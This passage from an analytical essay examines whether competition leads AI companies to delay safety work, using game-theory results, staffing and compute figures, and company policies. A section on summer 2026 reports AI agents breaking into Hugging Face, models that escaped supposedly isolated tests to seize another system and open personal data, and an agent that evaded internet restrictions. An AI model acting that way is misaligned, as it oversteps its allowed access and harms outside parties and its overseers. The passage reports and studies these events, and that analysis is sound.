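| **Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but still competes for the prize** | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
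| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first, because each makes the other stronger. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent, but none of these figures is the single correct answer.

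The shares also depend on how dangerous the scenario is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, which makes shared hazard the larger cause in this scenario.

Adding labs strengthens both effects, in line with the one-shot models described earlier. With two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each devotes the model's maximum of 95 percent, and the chance is 81 percent.

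### Impatience and doubt

The same equations can be used to test other explanations, such as impatience. If labs under a common rule discounted at 9 percent a year instead of 3, they would require a reduction of 0.75 points, like the labs in the third row of the table. They would still take about 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Impatience alone would make them spend half their computing power on capability research only if they valued a dollar received a year from now at about 37 cents. Ordinary discounting is therefore a poor explanation for a race at that speed.

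Doubt about the danger is a much better explanation. In Gan's model, the safety gained from a month's delay at a given speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so a lab that believes the danger is smaller sees less reason to wait. If all three labs put the chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12 percent, they would spend at least half of their computing power on capability research even if a lottery awarded the prize. By the same proportionality, if they put the chance below about 4 percent, they would do so even under a common rule chosen to suit them.

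If the risk is between 4 and 12 percent, the labs would go faster than they would jointly choose even if they were not competing to be first, because each counts only a third of the hazard. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, although he expects the risk in a full-speed race to be higher. If the leaders of AI companies estimate the risk of their own race at similar levels, the competition to be first may explain little of their haste.

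### One lab slows down

If rivals are the reason for racing, one lab's restraint might encourage the others to follow. Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Most of that improvement comes from the restrained lab itself, which accounted for a third of the hazard and now contributes almost none. The chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not reacted, and their reaction adds only about 4 percentage points to the improvement. But under Gan's formulas, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

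Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the benefit of a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, its rivals slow to 46 percent, and the industry gets 30 percent of the benefit it would get if a common rule held every lab to 10 percent.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may not. Their reaction depends on how large the prize is compared with each lab's existing business. With the values Gan uses, a very small cut in one lab's speed leaves the others' speed unchanged, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. This is less hopeful than the account by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too. A promise to follow the common speed would not hold in Gan's model either, because every lab would gain by breaking it.

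### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds one way to slow the labs without setting their speed. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead by doing more research, so the contest for the prize disappears.

Sharing a frontier also stops shared hazard from distorting the labs' choices. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the industry hazard it adds. When they share a frontier, each lab's research moves all three forward. An extra unit of research by one lab then changes both everyone's arrival date and the hazard by a third as much as if all three labs did the same. Because the benefit and the added hazard shrink equally, each lab prefers the speed that the common rule would set.

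This result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. If they delay publication or keep some research private, they gain a head start and some of the rivalry returns. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. In the model, openness slows progress by removing the reward for being first, so labs that want that reward have a strong incentive to keep their best work secret.

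### A contest fitted to the assumed speed

Gan sets the strength of the contest in his model by assuming that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then choosing the value of a month's lead that makes this an equilibrium. He does not derive it from evidence about real companies. Discounting and shared hazard explain 0.75 of the 8.3 points that such labs must require, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as doubt about the danger, pressure from investors or fear of a foreign rival, would inflate that figure.

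The results depend heavily on how much a month's lead matters. If it mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8 percent on capability research and take about 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95 percent and take less than 15 months. Gan acknowledges that the share of the required reduction he attributes to the contest depends largely on the assumed speed. In scenarios that would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no contest, however strong, makes labs settle on 50 percent.

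Gan also fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power, and the result depends on this. The labs in his model care only about their position at the end of the period and get nothing for serving customers along the way. If they could choose their safety effort, they would do a great deal of safety research, using the computing power that otherwise serves customers. The model therefore can't show that rivalry makes labs neglect safety research.

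In the model, if every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord, would leave labs with the same reason to raise capability research.

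### Testing the cause directly

The human experiment rules out the claim that developers take risks only when they doubt the danger or are impatient. Participants could see their exact risk on screen and had only minutes to wait for the result, yet they chose unsafe more than half the time. Rivalry may explain this, but some players may have just wanted the extra money or misunderstood the odds. An unsafe choice paid 1.4 tokens more per round whatever the rival did, or about 25 pence over nine rounds.

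A control group could separate these explanations. Its members could play the same game alone, or each player could receive half of the prize regardless of position. If unsafe play stayed near 56 percent, rivalry would not be the cause. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition the same in all three groups and changed only the maximum risk, so their data cannot show whether rivalry caused the unsafe play.

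In Gan's model, if labs believe that the danger is as high as 75 percent and still race at the assumed speed, ordinary impatience and shared hazard are not enough to explain their haste, but a valuable lead could explain it. This result and the reactions to rivals in the experiment make rivalry a plausible cause of haste. Neither study measures how much rivalry contributes at any actual company, which depends heavily on what the company's leaders believe about the danger.

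How labs respond to each other would be an imperfect test of whether rivalry is the cause. A lab that kept going after a rival paused might doubt the danger, but Gan's labs, which have no such doubts, also keep going at 35 percent. A better test would be whether a lab accepted a burdensome rule that bound its rivals equally. Such a rule would benefit a lab that raced only because of its rivals, but hurt one that thought the danger was negligible.

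Even a clear answer on whether rivalry causes haste would not explain the timing of safety spending. The maximum risk in the experiment is the same in every round, and Gan's scenario begins when AI is already dangerous. Neither includes the earlier, safer period when, according to the lag argument, developers put off safety work.

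## Whether safety effort has followed risk

The conduct of AI companies shows what happened while AI systems were still fairly harmless, a period that the experiments and Gan's scenario leave out. If the lag argument is right, companies invested little in safety in those years and sharply increased their effort once something went wrong. A company following the case for waiting would also invest little at first, but it would build safeguards as tests showed its models nearing a dangerous ability, without needing an incident. A company motivated by customers and liability would invest from its first product onwards.

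| | While models do little harm | As tests show a dangerous ability approaching | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lag argument** | Little effort | Little change | Sharp rise |
| **Case for waiting** | Little effort | Sharp rise | Small corrections |
| **Early investment** | Steady effort | Steady effort | Small corrections |

Dangerous abilities and incidents tend to appear at about the same time, so the top two rows are hard to tell apart in practice. A company that plans carefully can also set its trigger for action too high and learn from an accident that it should have acted sooner.

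### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up at most 3.4 percent of staff. A Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint carried, had requested the count after the companies declined to give their own figures.

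Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It chose to count generously, so it looked at staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report software faults for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that reducing risks from advanced AI was the daily job of far more people than the 119 attributed to it. xAI did not respond.

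The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half the week on safety may not mention it on LinkedIn. But even if Glass.ai missed two of every three safety staff, the share would be only about 10 percent. The count also combines people who work to prevent harm to users' mental health, which customers and courts already notice, with people who study whether models might escape human control.

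Headcount is also a poor measure of what a team can achieve. According to the same column, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, for which Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize.

A count from a single month cannot show whether the effort came late. Glass.ai would have to repeat the count, and even then a rise in safety staff might only reflect the companies' rapid growth. Anthropic's workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At a steady rate of growth, it would have had about 3,200 employees at the end of March 2026, and 119 safety staff would have been just under 4 percent of them. Anthropic could then have hired another 76 safety staff by September without raising their share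 of the workforce.

### Computing power and the 20 percent pledge

How a company divides its computing power is a better guide to its priorities than how it divides its staff, because safety researchers and product teams compete for the same chips. In October 2026, Anthropic published the financial details required to sell shares to the public. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026) puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

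Those totals combine the cost of developing models with the cost of running them for customers, so they can't be used to calculate the share spent on safety. They do show how easily safety spending could grow without becoming a higher priority. If Anthropic had devoted 5 percent of its computing budget, the share Gan assumes in his scenario, to safety in both periods, the amount would have risen from about $117 million to about $448 million, which could be mistaken for a much greater commitment to safety.

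In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. No such system existed, so this looked like early investment on a large scale.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team's chips came out of a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

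Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on what it promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the share the New Yorker reported would have been on track, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest.

A group of US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in the summer of 2024. They requested the actual percentage of computing power only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would keep it over several years, so it did not have to give a number (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It added that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said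 it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the goal as controlling superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. If the pledge covers all safety work, OpenAI could meet much of it by training chatbots with human feedback, which it would do for commercial reasons anyway.

The pledge also becomes less demanding as the company grows, since it applies only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of its total in July 2026.

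The episode fits premise 2 of the lag argument, that developers feel the cost of safety work immediately. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the chip shortage may have had other causes. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the firing and lost his influence because of it. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Managers may also have doubted that the research would work. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI would have given the team more chips if it had no rivals.

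Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. OpenAI had adopted the argument for later safety work as company policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Threshold policies should be the clearest evidence of planning, because a company writes them before it needs them. In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

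Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed this change in October 2026 among several reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei replied, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises his defence of the new policy as a need for flexibility. His wider reason is a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to show that companies can build AI responsibly. He has concluded that Anthropic's example influences other companies far more if it is at the frontier.

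Pausing only with a lead is close to what one would expect from Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model, because in that model only a leader can lower the danger by slowing down alone. The rewritten policy may therefore be both a sensible response to competition and evidence that competition weakens commitments. If several companies are close together and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause.

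The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

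The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous system prevents little additional harm if a similar one is already available. That is true of some dangers, such as instructions that a criminal could get from either company, but less true of a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a second such model is a second source of danger. The clause could also discourage carelessness, since a company gains less by cutting corners if OpenAI will then do the same. But it gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

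Anthropic changed its promise, but it then acted more cautiously than the new text required. Amodei writes that the company first had its Mythos-class models, which are strong at hacking, in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge. It kept them from general release until June, when it had better safeguards, and in the meantime offered them to selected partners for defending computer systems. He estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

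He also describes Anthropic's filters against biological weapons as a commercial burden. The company tightened them after trials of how much its models could help an attacker gave worrying results, and after it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. The filters stop so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Calvin's side says less about these costs. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that they were substantial but thinks other considerations partly compelled the company to act in several cases.

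Both decisions look more like a planned response to dangerous abilities than a response to disaster. In each case, Anthropic had evidence of what its models could do and acted before they caused serious harm. The decisions also fit premise 2, because Amodei presents caution as reducing the company's sales and its lead.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't measure how large these effects are. But it contradicts the most optimistic version of the early-investment view, in which safety always pays for itself.

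### The summer of 2026

Until July 2026, people who worried about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes relied mostly on laboratory tests for evidence. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs and explain when it first learned of the attack.

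Anthropic had similar trouble when four of its models reached real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An outside testing company had mistakenly left the internet connection on. One early model found a stored password, used it to gain control of another organisation's system and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

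How a company interprets an incident affects what it does next. Calvin points out that Anthropic first told Congress the break-ins were best understood as resulting from a configuration mistake, not misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. Better supervision of contractors would fix the problem if it was only a configuration mistake, but if the models' willingness to break into systems was also a problem, the company has to change how it trains them, which costs far more.

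Both companies then slowed some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed new security rules and a two-week pause in training, which Fortune (2026) described as following the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskiest.

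While dealing with the incident, OpenAI was also deciding how to classify a new model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. It confirmed that classification on 1 September, the first time it had done so for any model, and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

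A threshold policy determined who could use Astra and for what, but it did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI's cyber safeguards began before the Hugging Face attack. Months earlier, in February, the company had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as one level below Critical as a precaution.

A second round of restraint followed in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to different events, in which agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal,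 reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a finished model is the most costly of these decisions and fits the lag argument least well. No accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra had become public. OpenAI's own tests found the fault, and the company gave up the product before customers could complain. The summer's incidents may also have made managers take such test results more seriously.

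### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its security. This appears to be strong evidence that the company sacrificed speed for safety.

The delay is weaker evidence because Anthropic wanted to stop thieves from copying its models and other intellectual property. Better security benefits the public, since a stolen model could be dangerous. But a theft would also lose Anthropic a product that cost a great deal to build. Premise 3, that much of the benefit of safety work goes to others, therefore applies only weakly here, and self-interest may be enough to explain the decision.

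The delay may also have cost little compared with what Anthropic had at stake. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, and some investors had discussed a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Suppose a delay cost a full month's revenue and halved the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of a firm with $100 billion at stake, the delay would pay for itself if that chance was above about 0.75 percent a year. If Anthropic caused only a third of the danger, the threshold would be about 2.2 percent.

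A real delay could cost much less than a month's revenue, because customers keep paying for existing models. It could also cost more, if customers leave for a rival and do not return. Still, by this calculation, a company could accept a pause of a few weeks without being unusually public-spirited or expecting a catastrophe, though a year-long pause would be much harder to accept.

By raising AI companies' valuations, investors have given them more to lose in a disaster, but Mills (2026) notes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic need a steady supply of better models to justify those valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. To earn a profit on that money, companies have to keep customers from moving to competitors.

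### Calls for a common pace

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he had left Anthropic before his share options vested. Giving up the money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

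Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

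Anthropic did not make the same commitment about speed. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. It also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that raced only because of its competitors would take this position, but so would one that wanted credit for caution and expected no agreement, since it would not have to slow down until the others accepted.

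A company's lobbying is more informative than its essays, because laws can also bind its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic supported a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, than the legislature passed, and that in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block model releases. But Calvin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Anthropic has thus asked for common rules and also tried to shape them in ways that would leave it more freedom.

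Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI could have used the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September, to solve the coordination problem, but they did not try to. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump, who also signed it, has repeatedly said that he will not slow AI down. Mills reports concern about close ties between some outside evaluators and the industry, and says that the number and complexity of AI agents will make it extremely hard to review their behaviour as it happens.

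After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later listed this among the things Anthropic could have handled better, but the remark is consistent with his long-held strategy. If every company believes it must be first in order to be safe, a shared concern for safety gives each of them another reason to hurry.

### Chinese companies

Chinese companies offer a partial comparison because they compete under a different government and with different investors. For years they published very little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for 3.6 percent.

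By 1 December several leading companies had changed their practice:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for the most serious risks. It was the first major Chinese AI company to publish such tests.
- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model.
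- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing the model for download in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

This is the sharpest change in the record, and a sudden rise after little effort fits the lag argument well. The timing suggests that incidents can influence companies whose own models were not involved, since Chinese companies acted within a few months of break-ins by American systems.

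However, there were several other causes in the same months. A Chinese government policy document in September added loss of human control to its list of AI risks, and officials announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to withdrawal. Companies that expect regulation may prepare for it whatever they think of the danger. Researchers in Shanghai had also tested five leading downloadable models and found early forms of the abilities a system would need to escape control. Alibaba had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since it can charge for access. And publishing a safety report may reveal work that a company was already doing.

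Cooperation between governments has moved more slowly. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, expects self-interest to be more effective than agreements between leaders, because neither the Chinese government nor American investors want systems that nobody can control.

### How far the dates support the argument

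The most visible restraint of the period came in the ten weeks after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack. So many pauses would be unlikely to fall so close together if companies had been slowing down at planned thresholds or investing steadily in safety all along.

Some safety effort came earlier. OpenAI created the Superalignment team three years before the attack, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written threshold policies by the middle of 2024. Anthropic withheld its Mythos models in the spring of 2026. So the strict version of the lag argument, that developers do nothing until they see harm, is false. These examples don't rule out a weaker version, that companies make promises and set up teams early but commit large resources, or give up significant time, only when the danger is plain. The history of the 20 percent pledge supports this weaker version,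 though it involves only one team at one company.

Dangerous abilities also increased during the same summer. When OpenAI paused training in August, it was responding to an attack by its agents and had just concluded that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level. It might have paused that month under its threshold policy even without the attack, so the dates alone cannot establish whether the attack or the increase in dangerous abilities led to the pause.

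Most of the record also concerns speed rather than spending. A company could stop training for two weeks, fix a security fault and then return to its previous safety budget. Safety spending is central to the lag argument, but it is also what least is known about, because no company in this record has published yearly figures for it.

There is no comparison group either. Every leading developer had rivals throughout the period, and all of them heard about the July attack at about the same time, so nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved as a monopolist or what Anthropic would have done without the attack. Anthropic's sacrifices are also weak evidence of what ordinary commercial incentives produce, because the company is unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial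 interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people affected by its conduct. Its seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and they can accept losses that other investors might refuse.

### Records that could settle it

Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the monthly share of computing power and staff time they give to safety. The figures would have to separate work on faults that customers notice from work on rare disasters and on future systems.

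If a company had devoted 2 percent of its safety effort to rare disasters until June 2026 and 8 percent from September, that would fit the lag argument. If the share had instead reached 8 percent in February, when tests first showed strong hacking abilities, the company would appear to have planned its response. A share of 8 percent since 2023 would be evidence of early investment. Researchers would also need the dates of internal test results, because a rise in September could be a response to an undisclosed test in August.

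Comparing companies would help separate the effect of incidents from the effect of capability. If two developers had equally capable models and only one had an accident, a larger increase in safety effort at that company would suggest that the accident was the cause. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since the other company might also react to the news, as Chinese developers seem to have done.

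A binding version of the White House Accord would provide some evidence of how much companies would spend on safety if they acted together, which even complete spending records would not show. If the companies supported a version that required every signatory to spend more, they had probably been limiting their spending because of competition with one another.
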